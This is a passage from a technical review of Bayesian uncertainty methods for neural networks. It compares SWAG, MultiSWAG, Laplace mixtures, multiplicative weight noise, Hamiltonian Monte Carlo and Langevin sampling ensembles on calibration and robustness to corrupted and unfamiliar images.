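| Residual network | 23.6% | 23.8% | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Transformer | 28.7% | 23.8% | 66.9% | 55.6% |
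| Transformer, strong augmentation | 20.3% | 20.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |

DAMP reduced errors on corrupted images in every case. It doesn't average over any distribution of weights, so local uncertainty at prediction time can't explain these gains. With strong augmentation, its advantage for the transformer fell from 11 points to 1.5, as one would expect if the noise and the augmentation have much the same effect. However, the transformers with strong augmentation also trained for longer, and the basic comparison used a single run of each method.

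In the same study, noise added to the weights helped only slightly, and less than multiplicative noise did. The theory behind DAMP is less conclusive than the experiments. Its main theorem bounds the loss on corrupted images by the loss under some particular scaling of the weights plus a multiple of the weights' squared size. The theorem doesn't give the size of that multiple, and training uses random scalings rather than the one in the theorem.

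DAMP remains competitive. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), it was the second-best method without strong augmentation, 1.3% behind the new method proposed there.

Noise on the input images produces a similar trade-off in ordinary networks. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained for one pass on noisy images after every five passes on clean images. With Gaussian noise, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images fell from 52.6% to 47.5%, and the clean error fell from 25.7% to 24.9%. Making the noisy updates five times as large reduced the corrupted error further, to 43.5%, but raised the clean error to 26.9%. AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, reduced the corrupted error to 36.9% without added noise.

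Part of the robustness credited to local uncertainty in rank-1 networks may therefore come from training under noise. The heavy-tailed Cauchy factors, which gave the best accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images, would also imitate a wider range of corruptions. But DAMP uses a separate factor for each weight, so its results may not carry over to rank-1 networks. Its tests also measured only error, so averaging over draws could still improve the predicted probabilities. Running the earlier suggested comparison with each component's mean factors on corrupted images would test this.

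### More accurate posteriors can be less robust

Representing the posterior more accurately does not necessarily make a network more robust. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that it made networks less robust to several kinds of corruption. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior than variational inference does. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the Bayesian network was more than five points better on clean images.

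They trace the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. The corners of MNIST digit images are always black, so the weights attached to those pixels always multiply zero, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, these random weights pass it on to the rest of the network. Ordinary training with weight decay drives the same weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect. The same problem can arise whenever some combination of input pixels never varies in the training data.

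Node-based and rank-1 networks avoid this problem because they use a point estimate of W. Weight decay shrinks the unused weights, so multiplying them by random factors barely changes them. The limited uncertainty about small weights makes the posterior approximation worse but protects the networks from this kind of corruption. Good results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that an approximate posterior is accurate.

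An ensemble can also become more robust if its members rely on different features of the image. Trinh et al. (2023) trained ten networks with an extra term that pushes apart their sensitivities to the input, most strongly along the directions in which the training images vary most. The ensemble correctly classified 56.1% of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and 80.5% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, more than the node-based network or the ordinary deep ensemble did. Training took about three times as long as for a deep ensemble of the same size.

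## Adding a Gaussian around each member of a deep ensemble

Because the components of a rank-1 network share their weights, it is hard to tell whether they reach different modes. Two other methods start from a deep ensemble, which already covers several. They keep all K networks with separate weights and replace each point mass with a Gaussian:

q(w) = π₁ N(w; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(w; μ_K, Σ_K)

N(w; μ_k, Σ_k) is a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k, and the component weights π_k sum to 1. MultiSWAG estimates each Gaussian from the path of the network's weights late in training, while a mixture of Laplace approximations estimates each Gaussian from the curvature of the loss at the trained solution.

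The same method works with any approximation around a single mode. Seligmann and colleagues call the general form MultiX and list earlier examples, including ensembles of factorised Gaussian networks and of dropout networks. Two groups had found that dropout ensembles were more accurate than ordinary deep ensembles.

### A Gaussian from the path of training

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) proposed SWAG, the single-network version. SWAG continues training from a good solution with a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the mode instead of settling. It saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. For CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data and took one snapshot per pass after the 160th.

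With T snapshots w₁, …, w_T, the method computes three quantities:

- The mean is w̄ = (w₁ + … + w_T) / T.
- The diagonal covariance Σ_diag contains each weight's variance, which is the average of its squared values minus the square of its average.
- The low-rank covariance Σ_low uses the last R snapshots. Let d_t be snapshot t minus the average of the snapshots up to that point. Then Σ_low = (1/(R − 1)) Σ_t d_t d_tᵀ.

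The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low). The sum is halved because both matrices include each weight's variance. Averaging the matrices also weakens correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 0.01 and always move together. Their covariance is 0.01 in Σ_low and zero in Σ_diag. Averaging keeps each variance at 0.01 but halves the covariance to 0.005, so the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5.

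To draw a network, SWAG computes

w = w̄ + (1/√2) σ ∘ z + (1/√(2(R − 1))) (u₁d₁ + … + u_R d_R)

Here σ contains the standard deviations from Σ_diag, the sum runs over the R stored deviations, and the entries of z and u are independent standard normals. The z term moves each weight separately, while the u term moves all of them together along directions that training has recently taken. If the network has batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the training data, SWAG has to recompute these averages for each draw.

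The path of training is only an indirect guide to the posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested how well it matches the posterior in a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, by measuring how fast the loss rises along the main directions of the SWAG covariance. The posterior was wider in the directions where SWAG had more variance. But the path covers few of the network's millions of directions, and the researchers expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along a random one. They also found that deep networks violate the assumptions of an earlier theory, in which the snapshots have the same spread as the posterior.

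### Better predictions from three networks

Maddox and colleagues compared small ensembles of the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100:

| | NLL |
|---|---|
| 3 ordinary networks | 0.692 |
| 5 ordinary networks | 0.648 |
| 1 SWAG model | 0.660 |
| 3 SWAG models | 0.618 |

Replacing three ordinary networks with three SWAG models lowered the NLL by 0.074, whereas adding two more ordinary networks lowered it by 0.044. The three ordinary networks were already 82.1% accurate, and Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's advantage to better calibration.

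SWAG also changes the centre of each component. The mean w̄, called the stochastic weight averaging (SWA) solution, is a usable network and often predicts better than the end point of ordinary training. One explanation is that ordinary training stops near the edge of a region of good solutions, while the average lies closer to the middle. The results in the table therefore combine the benefits of a better centre and local uncertainty.

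Lowering a network's confidence can also improve its calibration. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the class scores by one number, chosen on validation data. When applied to the SWA solution, it often came close to SWAG on CIFAR. It was not effective when networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to classify images from STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. SWAG had a clear advantage in that test, so the spread around a solution can provide information that a uniform reduction in confidence does not.

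Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared its uncertainty on those classes with its uncertainty on the other five. SWAG and dropout separated the two groups best.

### Why a new mode adds more than another sample

Wilson and Izmailov favour new modes because weight settings that produce similar functions add little to the averaged prediction. But a second sample from the same mode still differs a little from the first, and drawing it requires no further training.

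A simple calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose the probability of the correct label has a variance of 0.04 between modes and 0.01 between draws from the same mode. If K modes are chosen at random according to their posterior probability, with S draws from each, the expected squared error of the average is

0.04/K + 0.01/(KS)

| Modes | Draws per mode | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
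| 1 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0450 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0041 |

Starting from one network with one draw, adding a second mode halves the error, while adding a second draw reduces it by only a tenth. But with ten modes, taking 20 draws from each reduces the error more than training an eleventh network. Doing better with one draw per network would take 13 networks. This fits Wilson and Izmailov's remark that local averaging becomes worthwhile after many networks have been trained, since finding another mode requires a full training run.

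The calculation treats each network as a random draw, but the members of a deep ensemble are near the peaks of the posterior. Their predictions have no sampling noise, but they can differ systematically from the average over the surrounding region, for example by being too confident. Adding a Gaussian of roughly the right shape around each member would remove this difference, whereas adding more networks would not.

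Wilson and Izmailov tested the first half of the argument on a regression problem with one input, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units. They ran 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate the true Bayesian prediction. A deep ensemble's prediction got closer to this one as they added networks, up to 50. Drawing more samples from a factorised Gaussian fitted by variational inference made almost no difference, and its prediction remained far too confident in the gaps between clusters of training points. The experiment did not include MultiSWAG, so it is evidence for covering several modes but not for adding a Gaussian to each.

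### MultiSWAG on corrupted images

MultiSWAG trains K networks from separate random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, draws weights from each Gaussian, and averages the resulting predictions. Wilson and Izmailov compared it with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer residual network and up to ten training runs. They applied 16 types of corruption at five severities. MultiSWAG used 20 draws per Gaussian, so its largest version averaged 200 predictions, compared with ten for the deep ensemble.

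The comparison also includes MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the K means without sampling from the Gaussians. It takes as much computation at prediction time as a deep ensemble, and it separates the effect of a better centre from the effect of the spread.

MultiSWA had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble, especially on heavily corrupted images, so part of MultiSWAG's advantage comes from better point estimates. But MultiSWAG's NLL was lower still, and at high severities it also had the lowest ECE. Because MultiSWAG and MultiSWA have the same centres, this is more direct evidence that local uncertainty helps than the rank-1 experiments provide.

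On mildly corrupted images, MultiSWAG helped most when there were only a few networks, but on severely corrupted images it remained clearly better than the deep ensemble even with many. Under Gaussian blur, for example, it beat the deep ensemble at every severity when K was small, and by a wide margin at high severities when K was larger. Neither this study nor the original work on Laplace mixtures used more than ten networks. Jordahn and colleagues later found that larger ensembles of ordinary networks do better on familiar data.

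A second experiment examined double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. Wilson and Izmailov trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, in some cases after assigning random labels to 10% or 20% of the training images. Their MultiSWAG combined five SWAG models, or ten when 20% of the labels were random. Ordinary networks showed double descent, most clearly with random labels. A single SWAG model reduced it, and with MultiSWAG the error fell steadily as the networks became wider.

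Increasing the number of SWAG models from one to ten also lowered the error at 20% random labels, so using several modes helped. The comparison did not include an ordinary deep ensemble, which might have removed the double descent without modeling local uncertainty.

### A Gaussian from curvature

The Laplace approximation needs no training path. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe how to apply it to a network that is already trained. Let L(w) be the full training loss, meaning the summed negative log-likelihood plus the weight decay term. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−L(w)). At a minimum w*, the slope is zero, so close to it

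L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at w*. Putting this into exp(−L(w)) gives a Gaussian:

q(w) = N(w; w*, H⁻¹)

Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights precisely and the Gaussian is narrow. Where the loss is flat, it is wide.

The earlier one-weight model shows how this works. Its output at x = 0 is w². Suppose the data consist of one observation of 4, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.2, and the prior is wide enough to ignore. Then:

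1. The loss is L(w) = (4 − w²)² / (2 × 1.2²), with minima at 2 and −2.
2. Its second derivative is (6w² − 8) / 1.2², which is 16/1.44 = 11.1 at both minima.
3. The variance is 1/11.1 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

Two Laplace approximations therefore recover the two peaks of width 0.3 assumed in that example. With 100 such observations, the curvature would be 100 times larger, so the standard deviation would fall to 0.03.

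The Gaussian is accurate only near the peak. The true posterior density is 24% of its peak value at w = 1.4, two standard deviations below the peak, and 7% at w = 2.6, two standard deviations above it. The Laplace approximation gives 14% at both points because a Gaussian is symmetric.

A Gaussian prior with standard deviation γ adds 1/γ² to the curvature in every direction. (*Laplace Redux* prints this term with a minus sign, but it must be positive.) If the data don't constrain a weight, its variance stays at γ², as in the prior. A Laplace approximation over all the weights could therefore have the same problem with unconstrained weights that Izmailov and colleagues found on corrupted images.

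### Restricting the approximation to the last layer

For a network with P weights, H has P² entries, or about 7.6 trillion for 2.75 million weights. Daxberger and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this number. One can keep only the diagonal, or treat each layer separately and write its matrix as a Kronecker product of two smaller ones. They also replace the second derivatives of the data term with an approximation that never gives negative curvature, since negative curvature would imply a negative variance.

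The option that needs the least compute and memory puts a distribution over only the last layer's weights and keeps point estimates for the rest. A last layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs has 2,560 weights, not counting biases. The full covariance matrix for these weights has 6.6 million entries, while a Kronecker-factored approximation stores about 66,000 numbers.

This version also makes prediction easy. The earlier layers turn an input into a fixed set of features, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. If the weights are Gaussian, so is the score. With two classes, a standard approximation averages over a score with mean m and variance v by applying the usual logistic function to

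m / √(1 + πv/8)

where π is the number 3.14. A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 without uncertainty, and 0.87 if its variance is 4. The network needs only one pass and no sampling. Dividing the score by a positive number never changes its sign, so in a two-class problem this method can lower a member's confidence but not change its answer.

### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen et al., 2021) applies a Laplace approximation to each member of a deep ensemble and averages the members' predictions. The method works with any set of already trained networks.

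In principle, each component weight π_k should be proportional to the posterior probability around that mode. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of this quantity, called the marginal likelihood or evidence:

Z_k ≈ exp(−L(w_k)) (2π)^(P/2) (det Σ_k)^(1/2)

P counts only the weights that have a distribution. The first factor is the height of the peak, and the others measure its volume. With one network weight and two equally high peaks with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6, the component weights would be 1/3 and 2/3.

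In practice, Eschenhagen and colleagues give every component a weight of 1/K. In a large network, the exact rule would be very sensitive to the widths of the peaks. Suppose two peaks are equally high, but the second is 1% narrower in each of 2,560 directions. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 0.99²⁵⁶⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹², so the first component would get practically all the weight. Small errors in the estimated curvature could thus reduce the mixture to a single Gaussian.

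### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

In theory, the Gaussian helps most clearly far from the training data. In a network with rectified linear units, moving an input far enough in one direction eventually makes the features grow in proportion to the distance t. The score for one of two classes becomes roughly a·t, where a is a constant, so an ordinary network's probability for that class approaches 0 or 1. If all five members of a deep ensemble favour the same class, the ensemble's probability also approaches 0 or 1, even though the input is unlike any of the training data.

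With a Gaussian on the last layer, the standard deviation of the score also grows in proportion to t, as bt. The averaged probability then approaches the chance that a standard normal variable is below a/b. If a and b are equal, it levels off at 84%, as would the average from a mixture of five such components that agree. Eschenhagen and colleagues show more generally that their mixture reduces overconfidence far from the data. Reducing it there doesn't guarantee good detection of unfamiliar photographs, because their features can be close to those of the training images.

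The experiments compared the mixture with deep ensembles and MultiSWAG on unfamiliar inputs, using five networks for each method. They also used corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C and, with three networks, ImageNet-C. Results on the corrupted images were mixed, and the ordinary deep ensemble was sometimes better calibrated. The last-layer version of the mixture leaves the features unchanged, so if a corruption distorts them, this version can only represent uncertainty about how to combine the distorted features.

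### Memory and computation

SWAG stores R deviations, the mean and the average squares, which makes R + 2 vectors as long as the network's weights. The table compares the methods for K networks with P weights each and, for MultiSWAG, S draws per network:

| | Numbers stored | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | KP | K |
| MultiSWA | KP | K |
| MultiSWAG | KP(R + 2) | KS |
| Laplace mixture, last layer | KP plus a small matrix per network | K |

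Eschenhagen and colleagues measured memory use of 55 megabytes for the deep ensemble, 58 for the Laplace mixture and 2,200 for MultiSWAG. Adding a Gaussian around each member therefore increased memory use by about 5% with the Laplace method and by a factor of 40 with MultiSWAG.

One can reduce MultiSWAG's memory use by drawing the weights in advance and discarding the covariance. With 20 draws per network, this means storing 20 copies of the weights instead of about 40. The batch normalisation averages also need recomputing only once per draw. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues recomputed them on a random 10% of the training images, so 30 draws required the equivalent of three forward passes over the whole training set.

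The methods differ less in training compute. Wilson and Izmailov report that MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble, because the snapshots come from the same runs. The Laplace mixture needs extra computation after training to measure the curvature, and usually some tuning of the prior's width. It is easier to add to an existing ensemble, though, because SWAG needs either snapshots from the original runs or several more passes of training.

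## Whether local uncertainty still helps as the ensemble grows

Most of the evidence for adding a Gaussian to each member comes from ensembles of ten networks or fewer. Jordahn and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 20 and found that the benefit usually disappears as the ensemble grows. When the test data resembled the training data, 20 ordinary networks generally predicted better than the same networks with local uncertainty added.

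### The experiment

They used five combinations of data and network:

- CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer and with a larger 28-layer wide residual network
- CIFAR-100 with the 16-layer network
- SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, with a small transformer trained from scratch
- QM9, a set of molecules, with a graph network that predicts their energy

For each combination, they trained 30 networks from different random starts. They then added local uncertainty with SWAG, with a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and with that Laplace approximation reshaped by a normalizing flow, a series of invertible transformations that turns a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. They also tested SWA, which uses averaged weights with no spread. All these methods start from trained networks, so the comparisons use the same training runs.

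Jordahn and colleagues drew 30 random ensembles of each size from these networks. The methods with spread averaged 200 draws, divided equally among the members. Two random sets of 20 networks out of 30 share about 13 members, so the 30 results for the largest ensembles are not independent.

The main measure was the log predictive density, which for a classifier is the NLL with its sign reversed. This table gives each method's average rank on it, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

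| Networks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

SWAG is best for one network and still slightly ahead at five. By ten, ordinary networks have the best average rank.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. The NLL for the 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 gives a better idea:

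| | CIFAR-10, 1 network | 5 | 20 | CIFAR-100, 1 network | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.120 | 1.022 | 0.799 | 0.755 |
| SWA | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 1.002 | 0.796 | 0.754 |
| SWAG | 0.146 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.960 | 0.802 | 0.772 |
| Laplace | 0.187 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.779 |

On CIFAR-10, SWAG improves a single network's NLL by 0.069 but worsens that of an ensemble of 20 by 0.007. Local uncertainty therefore does little harm in a large ensemble, but it adds computation without improving NLL.

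The reversal did not happen in every case. On the film reviews, the Laplace approximation tied with ordinary networks at 20 members. On the molecules, SWAG and the flow remained slightly better than ordinary networks, although SWA did better than both.

The residual networks normalised each image separately, because batch normalisation makes the likelihood of one image depend on others. Jordahn and colleagues repeated some tests with batch normalisation and found the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation lowered the NLL of a single network from 0.949 to 0.885 but raised the NLL of an ensemble of 20 from 0.672 to 0.708.

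These findings don't contradict the earlier results for MultiSWAG, because its clearest advantage was on heavily corrupted images, and Jordahn and colleagues tested no corrupted images.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the cost of tuning

The experiments included out-of-distribution detection. The CIFAR networks had to recognise images of house numbers and images from the other CIFAR dataset as unfamiliar. The text networks had to do the same with financial news, and the molecular networks with molecules from another collection.

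Small ensembles with local uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ensembles and also predicted better on familiar data. At 10 and 20 members, they were only slightly better at detection, and their predictions on familiar data were worse. On CIFAR-100, for example, 20 SWAG models had an NLL of 0.772 and an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.755 and 0.049 for 20 ordinary networks. No method was best at detection on every dataset. On the molecules, SWA again did better than SWAG, so the gain there didn't require local uncertainty.

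Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer methods when memory allows only a few networks, and an ordinary deep ensemble otherwise. The computation needed for tuning is another reason to prefer the ordinary ensemble. To choose SWAG's learning rate, they tried 21 values for each network. With the 16-layer network, each attempt took 100 passes over the data, as many as the original training run, so tuning SWAG for one network took enough computation to train 21 more.

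### Three checks on the result

A shortage of weight samples probably did not put the large ensembles at a disadvantage, even though each of 20 members received only ten of the 200 draws. Predictions had stopped improving by 200 draws. In the earlier example of sampling noise, that many draws would add only about 0.00004 to the loss, far too little to explain differences of 0.004 or more. Dividing the draws equally among members also helped slightly in nearly every case, compared with choosing a member at random for each draw.

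Equal component weights were another possible problem, because a mixture might do better if it relied more on its best members. Jordahn and colleagues fitted the weights to validation data for the 16-layer networks. The fitted weights were almost exactly equal, with a normalised entropy of 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100, where 1 means perfectly equal. In an ensemble of 20, the first value corresponds to weights that typically differ from 0.05 by about 1%. With only 2,000 validation images, chance alone should produce larger differences than this. The fitting procedure may have stayed close to equal starting values, which would make the result weaker evidence that equal weights are best.

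In the third check, Jordahn and colleagues varied the spread of the Gaussians by multiplying every covariance matrix by the same factor λ, between 0.001 and 1. A factor of 0.25 halves every standard deviation, and a factor of 0.001 nearly turns each Gaussian back into a point. Shrinking the covariances improved the log predictive density in nearly every case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Since the centres stayed fixed, this is direct evidence that the original Gaussians were too wide for use in an ensemble.

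The best width is not necessarily zero. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate widths did better than both the full Gaussians and the ordinary ensemble, most clearly with five and ten members. (The paper is inconsistent about the five-member case, which it also describes as the one exception in which shrinking didn't help.) The advantage of intermediate widths became smaller as the ensemble grew. These scores come from test data, so choosing the best λ afterwards makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

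### Calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

Jordahn and colleagues tuned SWAG and the Laplace approximations so that each network predicted as well as possible alone. They suggest that this may be the wrong aim for an ensemble, because averaging well-calibrated networks can produce predictions that are not confident enough. Their ECE values on CIFAR-100 support this explanation:

| Networks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
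|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| Laplace | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Laplace with flow | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.103 |

The method with the best calibration for one network has the worst for 20. A short calculation shows why:

1. A prediction's confidence is its largest class probability. The largest value of an average can't exceed the average of the largest values, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average.
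2. A single network with the flow is 73.5% accurate and has an ECE of 0.013. Its average confidence is therefore at most 74.8%.
3. An ensemble of 20 is 79.1% accurate, but its average confidence still can't be much above 74.8%. Its ECE must therefore be at least about 0.043.

Ordinary networks are overconfident. A single network is 73.6% accurate, and its ECE implies an average confidence of at most 80.2%. Averaging the predictions of several networks can lower confidence and raise accuracy until they match. Local uncertainty also corrects overconfidence, so combining it with averaging makes the model underconfident.

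This explanation also fits the shrinking experiment, since narrower Gaussians make each member more confident. One could test it further by tuning the spread for the whole ensemble, or by rescaling the ensemble's final probabilities to restore its confidence. If local uncertainty adds useful information beyond lowering confidence, an ensemble that includes it should then predict better than an ordinary ensemble with the same rescaling. Accuracy was similar for all methods in the larger ensembles, so it gives little sign of such information.

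Underconfidence doesn't explain every case. With twenty 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10, SWAG had nearly the same ECE as the ordinary ensemble (0.009 against 0.007) but slightly lower accuracy (95.8% against 96.1%).

### Shifted means, crude shapes and priors

SWAG's shifted means, the averaged weights of SWA, can help or hurt. With ensembles of twenty 16-layer networks on CIFAR-10, SWA lowered the NLL from 0.139 for ordinary networks to 0.134, but SWAG raised it to 0.143. With the 28-layer network, SWA was worse than ordinary networks (0.130 against 0.120). On the film reviews it was much worse (0.420 against 0.388), perhaps because the extra training increased overfitting.

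SWA is only an approximate control for SWAG's spread, because Jordahn and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method and the two methods' centres can therefore differ. The shrinking experiment avoids this problem.

Another possibility is that a Gaussian is too crude. The flow partly addresses this objection because it can represent more complicated shapes. It improved the average rank of a single network from 3.1 to 2.4, but at 20 members it was slightly worse than the simple Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-100, the NLL for 20 networks rose from 0.802 with one transformation to 0.805 with ten and 0.820 with thirty. A better fit to the last layer's posterior therefore did not solve the problem. The flow left the earlier layers fixed, however, so a better approximation over the whole network could give a different result.

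Jordahn and colleagues also mention poor priors as a possible explanation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* gives some evidence against this. On film reviews, Gaussian, logistic and mixture priors gave similar accuracies of 86.6%, 86.9% and 86.3%. Networks with a Gaussian prior also did better than ordinarily trained networks over a wide range of prior widths. These tests used accurate sampling, so they don't rule out that a prior interacts badly with a crude approximation.

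A last possible cause is that the approximations depend on how the network is parameterized. Two sets of weights can give the same function, yet Gaussians of the same shape centered on each can give different predictions.

Two methods that train with noise from the start gave mixed results. Ensembles of 20 dropout networks had a better log predictive density than ordinary ensembles on the film reviews and molecules, but not on the CIFAR datasets with the 16-layer network. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that dropout did better where it did because it regularised training better. The variational method IVON, which fits a factorised Gaussian, showed the usual reversal with the 16-layer network on both CIFAR datasets. It did poorly with the 28-layer network, the film reviews and the molecules, though Jordahn and colleagues think more extensive tuning could improve these results. Comparisons using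 either method can't separate the value of local uncertainty from the effect of noise on training, and the same is true for rank-1 networks.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo against 50 networks

If crude approximations are to blame, better sampling should restore the benefit. The most thorough test is in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer residual network. For CIFAR-10, the researchers ran three chains from separate starts and kept 240 samples from each. Every sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the full training set.

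The resulting average had better accuracy and NLL than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. The table shows each method's average results over three runs on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

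| | Accuracy | Agreement | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

So a large ensemble of point estimates doesn't necessarily perform as well as Bayesian averaging can. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was also better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers and 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100. Unlike the Gaussian methods in large ensembles, it improved detection without worsening predictions on familiar images. Its poor accuracy on corrupted images matches the problem with unconstrained weights described earlier.

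This result doesn't isolate local uncertainty, because one chain travels far beyond the neighbourhood of a single trained network. When the researchers plotted the posterior on the plane through three samples from the same chain, the samples appeared to lie in separate peaks. By a standard diagnostic, one chain varied almost as much as several chains together for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. With a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. The posterior therefore seems to contain large connected regions with many different functions, so small Gaussians around separate modes do not describe it well.

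The sampled weights also varied widely, and for most of them the true posterior's standard deviation was close to the prior's. Narrower Gaussians still worked better, probably because a wide Gaussian also puts probability outside the curved regions where the network fits well, while the sampler follows those regions.

The study left out data augmentation, which most practical image classifiers use, and trained on only 40,960 images. The single networks were therefore weak, so averaging could improve on them more. Sampling also took about 50 million passes over the data, compared with 25,000 for the 50 separate networks.

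### Sampling around each trained network

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combine a deep ensemble with sampling that needs less computation. They train several networks and start a separate chain at each one, so their work addresses a similar question to the one Jordahn and colleagues asked. The sampler moves through weight space at a constant speed. At each step, the gradient of the log posterior turns it towards more probable weights, and random noise changes its direction slightly. Each chain spends 50,000 steps moving away from its starting point and adjusting the sampler's settings, then takes 10,000 more steps, from which the method keeps 100 or 1,000 samples.

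The table gives the NLL on several classification tasks. The two ensembles in each row have the same number of members, between 4 and 12:

| Data | Parameters | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Sampled ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals | 850 | 0.404 | 0.168 | 0.309 | 0.167 |
| Handwritten digits | 7,452 | 0.299 | 0.209 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Clothing, small network | 7,452 | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.486 | 0.430 |
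| Clothing, larger network | 61,706 | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Film reviews | 106,190 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.491 |

Sampling helped in every row of the table. On another version of the film review task, the two ensembles tied at 0.544. The sampled ensembles had better log predictive densities than the deep ensembles on each of six small regression problems.

Part of this gain may come from better-fitting networks. In the regression tests, sampling cut the typical prediction error from 0.120 to 0.034 on one dataset and from 0.081 to 0.033 on another. The deep ensemble's members had stopped training early, while the chains continued for 60,000 steps with a prior that limited overfitting. Training the original networks for as many steps with the same prior but no noise would show how much the uncertainty contributed. The chains did not meet the usual standards for convergence,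 so they only approximate the posterior around each starting point.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now practical and should replace simpler approximations. On airfoil, a dataset of 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, a single chain with 1,000 samples predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 separately trained networks and took less time to produce. This is the opposite of the result for SWAG and Laplace, but it comes from a network with only three hidden layers of 16 units. On the same dataset, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that most of the gain from combining chains came from the first few, although predictions kept improving slowly up to 10,000 chains.

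The original sampler needs the full dataset for every gradient. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) studies mini-batch versions, which make larger networks feasible. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling an 18-layer residual network with 11 million parameters gave an NLL of 0.26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30 for a deep ensemble. For a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, sampling improved the NLL from 0.99 to 0.77 on a small subset of ImageNet, with no change in accuracy.

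These networks were again less accurate than usual. The deep ensemble of 18-layer networks reached only 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% for single networks in Jordahn and colleagues' study. Fort and colleagues had already observed that local sampling helps less when the individual networks are more accurate.

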